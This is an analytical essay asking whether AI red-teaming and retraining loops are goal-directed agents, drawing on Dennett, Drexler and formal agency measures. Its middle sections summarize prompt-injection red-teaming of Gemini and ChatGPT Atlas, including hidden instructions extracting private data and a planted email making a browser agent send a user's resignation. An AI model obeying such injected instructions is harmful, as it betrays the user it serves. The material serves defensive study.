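# Applying formal criteria of goal-directedness to training and red-teaming pipelines

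## The training and red-teaming loop, and the claim that it is not an agent

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before an enemy does. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do this to the language models behind chatbots, coding tools and web-browsing assistants. A person or program searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and another scores the results. The developer then retrains the model on its failures and releases a new version, and the search begins again on that version. This cycle is an *adaptation loop*. The version that customers use between updates is the *frozen model*. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, do not change until the next release.

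It is hard to tell whether an adaptation loop is itself a goal-directed agent. The frozen model may do one narrow task and have no aim beyond the current request, but the loop around it can run for years and, if it works, makes the service harder to break with each round. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for having a goal, including whether ascribing a goal helps an observer predict the system, how the system would respond if its actions had different effects, whether its choices are consistent, and whether it recovers from disturbance. An observer can apply any of these to a loop as easily as to a model, though the verdict depends partly on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

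A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A frozen language model, for example, is a policy that maps text to text. A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer supposes a system to maximise. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which some outcome explains or predicts what a system does, and an *agent* here is a system with enough of it. The criteria disagree about how to measure goal-directedness and how much is enough.

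The AI industry uses the word "agent" more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses language models that direct their own processes and tool use. In this commercial sense, a "browser agent" is a model that clicks and types in a web browser. Calling a model an agent in this sense does not settle whether the model, or the loop that keeps retraining it, is an agent in the stricter sense.

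### The parts of the loop

The loop starts with the *red-teamer*, the person or program that searches for inputs that make the service fail. The red-teamer gets access to the current version and a description of the attack to attempt, which specifies what the attacker may manipulate (such as an email or a web page) and what counts as success. The red-teamer then passes on the attacks and the model's responses. Human testers did this work first and still do some of it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team at Google DeepMind found the first working attacks of this kind on the Gemini models by hand, but soon could not keep up because the models changed quickly and chance affected the results.

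The next part of the loop is the *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an output is a failure. It receives an attack and a response and passes on a label or a score. Shi and colleagues built a mechanical judge that returns 1 if the model's output contains the exact action the attacker wanted, with the user's private data in it, and 0 otherwise. Harmful advice is harder to define so exactly, so developers tend to use a second model trained to rate responses. The judge's errors pass straight into training. If it labels a harmful answer as safe, nothing later in the loop will correct the mistake, and training may even reinforce the answer.

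The *trainer* uses the scored cases to change the service. It usually adjusts the model's weights, either by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the right response, or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It can also leave the weights alone and add a filter, a monitoring rule or a warning in the model's instructions.

The last part is the *release gate*, the rule or person that decides whether the new version replaces the old one. It receives the candidate and its test results, which normally include tests of ordinary usefulness because a model that refuses every request is very hard to attack but useless. A candidate that passes becomes the new frozen model and the red-teamer's next target.

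People can fill any of these roles. OpenAI describes working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's staff triaged them. Some reports led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that monitor the model. In more automated loops, people still write the attack scenarios, choose the judge and the data, and decide what to ship.

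### Automated loops in 2025 and 2026

The Gemini loop has the most informative numbers. It deals with *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email to be summarised, and the model follows that instruction instead of the user's request. Shi and colleagues used several search programs to attack the model. Each program proposes a hidden instruction, measures how close it came to extracting private data, revises it and tries again. Another program then rewrites the successful attacks into many thousands of variants.

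To turn the attacks into training data, the team paired each one with an example of the right behaviour. They produced these examples by running the model with an added warning about private information, discarding every response that still obeyed the attacker, and keeping those that did only what the user had asked. They then fine-tuned on these pairs and also applied reinforcement learning, which resulted in Gemini 2.5. The training data included attacks through email, but the team held back attacks through calendar entries to test whether the training would generalise to them.

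The success rate of stored attacks made for the older Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% across 1,799 prompts. The team then had the search programs look for new attacks against the new model. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each search method's best attack succeeded.

| Route of attack | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | Tree search | 99.8 | 53.6 |
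| Email | Attacker model with a critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Random-text search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar (held back) | Tree search | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Attacker model with a critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Random-text search | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the mean drop in percentage points across the six rows. Training almost eliminated the attacks made of random text, but it barely affected the best attack in ordinary language on the route that the training data left out. They add that they would have overrated the new model if they had tested it only on the stored attacks. They also think its greater general ability helped the attackers, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow hidden ones better. Adding the written warning to Gemini 2.5 brought the 94.6% down to 6.2%, so a simple fix that left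 the weights unchanged did much of what the training had failed to do. All these tests were on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

In this case, resistance to attack was one of several properties the released model needed, and the attack scores did not determine the release decision. Shi and colleagues say that they did not change the training regime and had no influence on the choice of the final model beyond the normal selection process.

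OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster loop, applied to a browser agent that encounters untrusted text on nearly every page it opens. The red-teamer is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find injections. Before it commits to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The red-teamer uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so the red-teamer has an advantage over them. In one demonstration, a planted email led the browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

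When the red-teamer finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated browser agent against it, giving priority to attacks that defeat the current version. OpenAI had already released an updated version from one such round to all Atlas users. The company also adds techniques it observes real attackers using to the loop, and uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It published no success rates, so the post explains how the loop works but not how well. OpenAI says that adversaries will keep adapting and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved.

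OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published seven months later, gives figures for an attacker model of the same name. OpenAI trained the model by *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents improve by playing each other. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a genuine failure, and a varied group of defender models earned reward for resisting while still finishing their original task. GPT-Red attacked the older model GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public test arena and succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

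These are OpenAI's own measurements. The 0.05% comes from scenarios kept out of training, which makes it more credible, but the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker. A red-teamer newly trained against GPT-5.6 could well do better, as the search programs did against Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI reports that scaling self-play further has uncovered new attacks that break existing models. The sequence of releases is more relevant to whether the loop is an agent. Over about six months, increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI says that each release was more robust than the last.

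Academic work has taken the merger of the parts further. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a single set of weights for both sides. In one turn the model rewrites a seed request as an attack, in the next it answers the attack, and a separate rating model scores the exchange. Some seeds are harmless requests that merely look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so blanket refusal does not pay. With y_A for the attack, y_D for the response and r for a safety score between −1 and 1, the idealised game is

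min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

where E stands for the average. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its play alone, then the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The reasoning is short. A plain refusal scores 0 by assumption, so a defender can always secure an average of 0 and will not settle for less in equilibrium. And if some prompt would bring the score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, which contradicts equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the rating model, and the authors concede that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

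In experiments on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, self-play produced attacks 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. It also cut attack success by up to 95% on models that had already been through safety training. Because the 95% is a best case, the comparison of attackers is more reliable evidence about how loops behave. The attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using only a few themes.

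### Drexler's argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes viewing advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than as one self-improving agent with far-reaching aims. Each service does a task, such as translating, designing, driving, or developing, testing and upgrading other services. He lists adversarial testing by red teams among the useful services, so his account covers the adaptation loop. He claims that a system of this kind, including the part that improves it, need not be a single agent that maximises a utility function.

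He grants that an individual service can be modelled as a rational agent, but shows that this is almost no evidence that it has plans. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anything whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it maximised the average value of some utility function. But a system also meets these conditions if it never acts, is indifferent to every outcome, or acts only once and so cannot make inconsistent choices. A translation program that maps a sentence to a sentence cannot violate them, however much information about the world it contains.

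Combining such parts does not supply what they lack. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can interact in ways that leave all of them worse off than they might have been. Some services exist to oppose each other, with one proposing and another criticising, and the customer benefits from the conflict. For example, in the idealised form of Liu and colleagues' self-play game, the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. The two scores always sum to zero, so a utility function formed by adding them would leave the combined system nothing to maximise. Drexler also objects that somebody dealing with several agents can consult one and not its rival, and that treating them all as one entity assumes away that choice.

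Drexler's account of development bears most directly on the loop. He separates developing a service from the service itself. The product does not contain the system that develops it, and stable systems build other stable systems. In reinforcement learning, he distinguishes the developers, the training system and the trained model. The training system gives out rewards but does not receive them, so calling it a reward seeker mistakes its role. Development tasks are also limited, since a team or program has to finish an upgrade within a certain time and budget, and a process that does this efficiently will not spend effort on distant goals.

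Drexler expects the system as a whole to show tendencies that none of its parts intends. Software that provides value survives, services that earn money acquire resources, and competition improves technology. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light, and compares them to those of an economy or an ecosystem. Speaking of an economy's will may be useful, but in his view it does not make the economy equivalent to a willing agent.

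This argument shows that a system made of rational parts need not maximise anything as a whole, but it cannot show that any particular loop is not an agent, because the loop may still have a goal. Drexler was also arguing against a world-optimising agent, and a loop could be goal-directed in a more modest way, towards fewer successful attacks on one product, without resembling that. Near the middle of the report, he concedes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, and that the conditions for avoiding this need further study.

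### The objection from adaptive opponents

Translation, Drexler's favourite example, is an easy case for him because languages change slowly and the text does not adapt to defeat the translator. When a service is under attack, its opponents study it and change their inputs accordingly. A frozen model can respond only with the flexibility it gained in training. To keep the service reliable, the training and red-teaming loop has to detect new attacks, develop a response and install it. According to this objection, separating the product from its development keeps goal-seeking in the system but moves it from the product to the development process.

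The evidence for the premise is fairly good. Liu and colleagues start from the same observation, that the defence always lags behind when developers patch a static model after each discovery. The Gemini results quantify this problem, showing that the trained model resisted earlier attacks but not one that had adapted. Drexler's own text also gives the objection some support. He writes that service-providers need not seek to expand their capabilities, because that is a task for service-developers, who are themselves providers of a service. He calls the resulting regress "loopy, not infinite". A critic can accept all of this and reply that the loop is then the right place to look for an agent.

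The point about bounded tasks is also somewhat weaker because the critic is talking about the whole series of attack and retraining rounds. Each round has a budget and an end, but the series has no natural end as long as opponents keep coming, and OpenAI expects to be working on prompt injection for years.

A defender of Drexler could cite the theorem of Liu and colleagues. A model that really reached equilibrium would be safe against every prompt, so its loop could stop and all the competence would be in the frozen model. That is an ideal, however, and Shi and colleagues report the current academic consensus that training alone cannot fully remove the vulnerability. A better answer is that keeping up with opponents does not by itself amount to seeking a goal. An ecosystem keeps up with parasites without having a goal. A developer who retrains each month on whatever turned up in the logs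 will also keep up with attackers, perhaps quite well, but nothing in the process compares one course of action with another, which would make it a tropism in Drexler's vocabulary.

I think this answer is right but incomplete. The objection establishes that the loop adapts, but not what kind of adaptation occurs. To justify calling it "goal-seeking", we need to look more closely at how the loop picks its patches.

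### A worked example

A small numerical example makes the difference between kinds of adaptation exact. A service faces attacks from two families, *a* and *b*. The loop can install one patch at a time, and D is the family it aims the patch at. X is the family the patch actually blocks, which is D with probability p = 0.9 and the other family otherwise. T is the family of the live attack, which is *a* with probability q = 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2. The outcome U is 1 if the service blocks the attack (X = T) and 0 otherwise. X and T are drawn afresh and independently for each attack, so the percentages below are long-run averages. In this basic version, the attackers do not react to the patch.

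A patch aimed at *a* can succeed in two ways. It can work as intended and meet an attack from *a*, or it can miss and happen to meet an attack from *b*:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

For a patch aimed at *b* the same sum gives

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

So aiming at *a* blocks 74% of attacks and aiming at *b* blocks 26%. For any p and q, the advantage of *a* over *b* is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which here is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Aiming at *a* is therefore better when p and q are both above or both below one half.

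Two loops can arrive at the better patch in different ways. The *outcome-selecting loop* tries each patch, counts the attacks it blocks, and keeps the one that blocks more. It needs no estimate of p or q and no theory of why a patch works. A developer who compares candidate versions by their attack success rates before release is running something like this loop. The *log-following loop* counts the attacks in its log and patches against the most common family, without measuring what patches do. A developer who retrains on the most frequent reported failures and ships the result without measuring it is closer to this second loop. Real pipelines mix the two. The frozen model is the service with its patch already in place, so D is fixed and the model cannot change it.

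With the numbers as given, both loops settle on *a* and block 74% of attacks, so a record of their choices cannot distinguish them unless something changes. If the attackers shift so that q falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the frozen model still aims at *a* and blocks only 26%. Both loops move to *b* and return to 74%, the log-following loop once its log has caught up. If q instead stays at 0.8 but the patching tool malfunctions and p falls below one half, patches usually block the family they were not aimed at, and *b* becomes the better aim. The outcome-selecting loop detects this on its next trial, but the log-following loop keeps aiming at *a* because its log has not changed.

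## The intentional stance and its Bayesian version

Someone who saw only the patches that the two loops in the example install could say that each loop wants to block attacks. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that ascribing them to it predicts what it does, regardless of what it is made of or how it came about.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how a person might predict a chess computer's next move. Using the *physical stance*, they would work out the move from the machine's electrical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but would take an absurd amount of labour. Using the *design stance*, a person who knows the program assumes that each part does its job and follows the instructions through to the move. Using the *intentional stance*, a person ignores the program, treats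 the computer as a rational player with information about the board and the goal of checkmate, and predicts the best move given that information and goal.

Design-stance predictions fail when a part breaks. Intentional-stance predictions fail then too, and also when the design is poor, because they assume that the machine will find the best move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had little choice but to treat them as rational. The choice of stance depends on the observer's purpose. In his example, the opponent takes the intentional stance, the redesigner the design stance and the repairman the physical stance.

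Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned the intentional strategy into a criterion for having beliefs. An observer ascribes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been in a position to learn, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs or purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act to further those desires. Anything whose behaviour this procedure predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a true believer. The criterion is very liberal, since Dennett says the strategy works a little on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even on lightning. Drexler used his comparison with plants to deny that an economy of services has a will, but for Dennett the comparison would only show that the economy is a weak case of an intentional system.

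The rule does exclude some things, such as lecterns. Dennett rejects the idea that a lectern stands still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, since this adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. The same applies to the frozen model in the worked example. It aims at family *a* until someone replaces it, and saying that it wants to block *a* predicts nothing further.

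### What the goal predicts for an engineer and for an attacker

An engineer who can read the code of the log-following loop can predict every patch from it. Being told that the loop wants fewer successful attacks teaches her nothing new, and it would mislead her when the patching tool malfunctions, because a rational blocker of attacks would then switch to *b* and this loop does not. Dennett warned that this kind of design weakness would defeat intentional predictions. For the outcome-selecting loop, the code ("try both, keep the one that blocks more") is almost a statement of the goal, so it hardly matters which one she uses.

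With a real pipeline, nobody can work out from reading the training program, even a short one, how the retrained model will respond to an attack it has never met. The engineer might well forecast from the goal instead, and the Gemini results show how accurate that forecast would have been. If the loop's goal was fewer successful injections, attacks through calendar entries should have become less successful, even though the training data contained only attacks through email. They did for two of the three search methods, but attacks found by tree search, the strongest method, succeeded almost as often as before. A forecast that the model would improve only against email attacks would have been nearly right about tree search and badly wrong about the other two. An observer could defend the goal by adding that the loop had no exposure to calendar attacks and so lacked the relevant beliefs. Dennett's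 rules allow this only if the observer says so beforehand. Added afterwards, the explanation fits a result that is already known and predicts nothing, like the beliefs one could attribute to the lectern.

An attacker outside the company sees only the releases, so he cannot tell whether the developer changed the weights, added a filter or rewrote the model's instructions. He can still make useful predictions by assuming that whatever is patching the model wants fewer successful attacks. An attack that many people are using will probably stop working soon, and close variants of it may stop working too. A family of attacks that few people use will keep working for longer. In the worked example, he would predict that the patch follows the attackers from *a* to *b*, and he would be right about both loops. He would not know which loop he was facing, and if it was the log-following one, his prediction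 would fail during the malfunction.

So the same ascription is useful to the attacker but not to the engineer. In 1971 Dennett accepted this relativity and wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he found it intolerable that an artefact might have beliefs from one person's point of view but not from a cleverer person's. He revised his position to say that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

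He defends this with a story about Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street by physics alone. They foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, but they miss something if they do not see that countless other movements, or a different broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. An engineer who knew only the training code could miss a similar fact about a red-teaming pipeline. Google DeepMind's written warning showed that a change to the instructions can replace retraining, and an attacker trying to extract private data meets much the same obstacle either way. Describing the pipeline by the attacks it blocks captures this equivalence, which a description of the training code leaves out.

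The philosopher Jonathan Bennett turns the point into a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so it is worth saying that the animal wants food. Both loops in the example fail this test, because one short procedure produces everything each loop does. A large pipeline does better. OpenAI responded to the UK AI Security Institute's findings with several different kinds of change, whose common feature is that they make attacks harder. However, people chose the changes, so the unity Bennett requires may belong more to the staff than to the software.

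Dennett's treatment of simple devices also distinguishes the log-following loop from a truly goal-directed system. He grants a thermostat only beliefs with very little content, because the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank if someone attached it to a float and a valve. As a designer adds more ways of sensing and heating the room, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and it becomes more natural to say that its beliefs are about heat. The log-following loop is close to the plain thermostat, because the same program could run a help desk that always dealt with the most common complaint.

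### Patterns and description length

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used information theory to make the vague phrase "how well it predicts" more exact. Suppose a printed frame has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them one at a time takes 900 bits. If the frame shows regular black bars with a few stray dots, sending the rule for the bars and then the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Two observers may pick out different patterns in the same data, and both patterns can be real.

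Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, connects this idea to standard statistics. The length to minimise is the bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to correct its errors:

total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

A very simple model needs many corrections to reproduce the data, while a model that repeats the data word for word needs none but is as long as the data. Bayesian inference involves the same tradeoff if each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its prior probability. The hypothesis with the shortest total length, counting its corrections, is then also the most probable given the data.

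For a loop that chooses between two families, a full list of its choices takes one bit per round. Suppose that it takes 40 bits to state the rule "it aims at whichever family is better to block", and that this rule gives each actual choice a probability of 0.95. Each round then takes 0.074 bits instead of 1, a saving of about 0.93, so the rule and the encoded choices together become shorter than the full list in the 44th round. A few releases are far too short a record for the goal to count as a real pattern in the patches alone. The 40 bits are only an illustration, but any rule in a general-purpose language will take more than the five bits needed to list five rounds.

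### Agents and devices as competing hypotheses

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation a computer can do. It compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. An *agent* is described by a utility function and the assumption that it usually picks the best action for that function in its environment, but picks some other action with probability ε. The scheme has no separate category for the design stance, so a summary of the training code counts as a device.

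An observer does not know in advance which device or which agent to consider, so the method averages over many of both. If w is the weight that the observer gives to each candidate beforehand, then

M_d = sum over devices d of w_d × P(behaviour | d)

M_g = sum over utility functions u of w_u × P(behaviour | agent with u)

With equal prior odds for the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

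The answer is a degree of belief that the system is an agent, and it depends on the observer's prior weights, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. They illustrate this with Dennett's examples. Physics easily explains the path of a falling stone, but the hypothesis that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays the board game Go well without searching ahead, counts as an agent because its goal can be stated in a few words, while a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of network weights.

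The last case complicates the earlier comparison between the frozen model and the lectern. The frozen model in the worked example has one constant setting, which is easy to state. A real released model has billions of weights and reacts to thousands of different hidden instructions. Even though its weights never change, the simpler description by this criterion might be that it is trying to finish the user's task and ignore those instructions.

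Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 combinations and about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. An agent knew the map, and its goal was to reach one particular balloon of the four. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the path. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 is a tenfold difference in probability.

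| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

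The verdicts mostly match what a person would say. The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue one still favours an agent, because few simple reaction rules would have reached it. A simple reaction rule explains the triangle turning at walls far better than a desire to avoid them does. For the path that changes direction midway, the result depends on whether the agent hypothesis allows a change of goal. If it does not, its figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14 and the device hypothesis is favoured.

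A high probability for one kind of description may mean only that the other kind is worse. For example, the method classifies the random path as a device with 92% probability, but a fair choice among four moves, repeated 100 times, has a figure of 138.6, which is better than the figure for either description.

The tests also favor explanations based on goals, because the devices only had information about the next cell. A device with a rule for every square of the grid could have gone straight to the magenta balloon. The observer decides how much weight to give such a rule.

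### Five rounds of patching

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on that choice. Suppose that a loop patches the dominant family in each of five rounds. The agent hypothesis is that the loop wants to block as many attacks as possible, believes that patches usually work, and makes the best choice with probability 0.95. The device hypothesis is a coin flip. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and five rounds give

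1.9⁵ ≈ 24.8

or about 25 to 1. With equal priors the probability of an agent is 96%.

The coin is a weak competitor, though. A device defined as "patch the dominant family" predicts all five choices with certainty, whereas the agent hypothesis gives them a joint probability of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774. If this rule is the only device, the probability of an agent drops to 44%. Suppose the observer considers both devices and divides the prior weight for devices between them:

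| Share of the device weight on "patch the dominant family" | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 44% |

Two people can have the same evidence, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still belong in different rows of this table. An engineer who has read the code of the log-following loop belongs near the bottom, while an attacker who has never seen the code and can think of a hundred other rules belongs near the top.

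More rounds of the same kind will not usefully bring them closer together. The device hypothesis would slowly gain probability, but only because the agent hypothesis allows for a 5% error that never occurs. With no error allowance, both hypotheses predict every choice perfectly, and the odds stay at their prior value however long the record is.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two objections to the method that apply here. One is that a system with only a few possible behaviours already has about the shortest description it can have, so attributing a goal to it cannot shorten that description. We see this when we apply the formulas of Orseau and colleagues to five two-way choices. They average over every error rate from 0 to 1, which gives the agent a probability of 1/6. A device that learns how often it patches the leading family also gets 1/6, so they tie.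 But suppose that *a* led in three rounds and *b* in two, and that the device has to learn a separate response to each named family. It then gets 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, half the agent's probability. The loop has done the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the observer labels its choices.

When there are only two options, the averaging also gives the record a probability of 1/6 under the odd hypothesis that the loop wants attacks to succeed but always chooses wrongly. This problem mostly goes away with four moves, as in the grid, because an agent that always errs could still make any of three wrong moves.

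Kenton and colleagues also object that the method uses only the system's actual behaviour and can therefore count luck as agency. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It is well suited to reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Likewise, if *a* dominated all five rounds, a frozen model with its patch fixed on *a* has the same record as either loop and gets the same 25 to 1 over a coin flip. Kenton and colleagues propose asking instead whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects, which makes the test causal rather than purely behavioural. A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), keeps the comparison with chance but does not compare the goal with a class of devices.

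Orseau and colleagues' method can use evidence of adaptation if the record happens to contain some. Suppose the patching tool malfunctions and p falls to 0.3. A patch aimed at *a* then blocks 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of attacks, and one aimed at *b* blocks 62%, so the outcome-selecting loop switches to *b*. Compared with a "patch the dominant family" rule that also errs 5% of the time, each such round multiplies the odds for the goal by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and two rounds outweigh a prior of 300 to 1 against it. But the method does not require the observer to look for a malfunction. A device that tries both patches and keeps the one that blocks more also still fits perfectly, because that is the loop's code.

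A principled prior does not by itself settle whether a system is an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that halves a description's weight with every bit of its length in some programming language. A program that works out the best action for a given goal is itself a device, so a system's description as an agent can never be much shorter than its shortest description as a device. The gap is at most the length of that program. They also consider penalizing devices for computing time. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent description incurs no penalty for planning and almost everything may then look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, which may be sensible but means that somebody has to decide where the line between devices and agents falls.

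### One system with many interpretations

Two companion papers raise a deeper doubt. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study what they call *as-if agency*, which means treating a system as if it were an agent without deciding whether real agency requires something more. They regard a mechanical description and a description by goals as compatible explanations of the same system. They also assume that the observer knows much more than Orseau and colleagues assumed, including the system's whole policy and therefore how it would respond to inputs that never arrive.

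The observer then looks for an imagined environment, with a success signal, in which this policy is the best possible one. Success is an event that may happen at any step, and the supposed goal is to make it happen at least once. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. It represents both what the system "believes" and what it "wants", and the two are hard to separate. A goal such as a low rate of successful attacks also fits this format if success means blocking one attack picked at random beforehand. The chance of success then equals the average share of attacks that the service blocks.

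Every system has at least one such interpretation, and usually many. If success is impossible whatever the system does, all policies are equally good, so every system is optimal. That case is trivial, but *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves the stronger result that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some environment. Such an environment can be constructed by making success permanently impossible as soon as the system deviates from the policy. For example, the frozen model is uniquely optimal in an environment where a single patch against *b* makes success impossible.

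Conversely, only a deterministic policy can be uniquely optimal. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it. For example, a loop that flipped a coin between *a* and *b* could be optimal only if always choosing *a* would do just as well. This result can fail when the comparison includes only systems with limited memory. A driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit may do best by turning off at random.

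So a goal can uniquely determine a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, but being deterministic is not what people mean by being an agent. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite Orseau and colleagues' approach as one that will have to overcome it. In the second paper, they doubt that agents and non-agents can be distinguished this way even in principle. The theorem implies that each of the two loops, like the frozen model, is perfectly rational under some goal and some set of beliefs. An observer who knows both policies can still tell the loops apart, because they respond differently to a malfunction.

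More encouragingly, the papers show that once an interpretation fits, the observer can keep the goal after each new observation and update only the beliefs, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. One peculiarity is that the system must assume it has not yet succeeded, because nothing it does would matter if it had. So an observer who interprets a loop as trying to block attacks in the first round doesn't need to invent a new goal for it in the second.

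The worked example illustrates this multiplicity, because reversing both the adaptation loop's goal and its belief about p leaves its best choice unchanged. A loop that aims its patch at *a* might want to block attacks and believe that p is 0.9. It might equally want attacks to succeed and believe that p is 0.1, since a patch aimed at *a* would then let 74% of them through.

McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework provides no way to decide which interpretation is better or more natural. They call this a crucial missing component and suspect that the answer lies in limited cognitive resources. Dennett's informal version fills the gap in two ways. It rejects the environment that punishes every deviation, because specifying that environment requires already knowing the whole policy, and doing so adds no predictions. It also restricts beliefs to those the system ought to have, given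 what it has been exposed to. The outcome-selecting loop has measured what its patches do, so it ought to believe that they usually work, which rules out the reading on which it wants attacks to succeed. The log-following loop has never measured a patch, so nothing in its experience supports one belief about p over the other. An observer who says that it wants to block attacks is relying on what its designers built it for.

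## Maximum entropy goal-directedness as a measure for the loop

With Orseau and colleagues' method, the probability that a patching loop is an agent ranged from 44% to 96%, depending on which mechanical rules the observer compared with the goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) removes that choice by always comparing the goal with random guessing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that an observer can predict it by assuming it optimises that function. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance. MEG gives a score but does not set a threshold for counting something as an agent.

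### Building the score

The observer starts with a causal model, which lists some variables and how each depends on the others. They choose one or more variables as decisions and add a candidate utility function. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse smells where the cheese is and moves left or right. The candidate utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

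The observer then works out how something with this goal would behave. It might pursue the goal well or badly, so the observer considers every level of average utility that some policy can reach. Several policies may reach the same level. For example, a mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left, also succeeds 80% of the time overall. At each level, the observer keeps the policy with the highest *entropy*, the one whose choices are most random, because any further pattern would be an assumption that the goal does not justify. At the 80% level, this policy succeeds 80% of the time on both sides.

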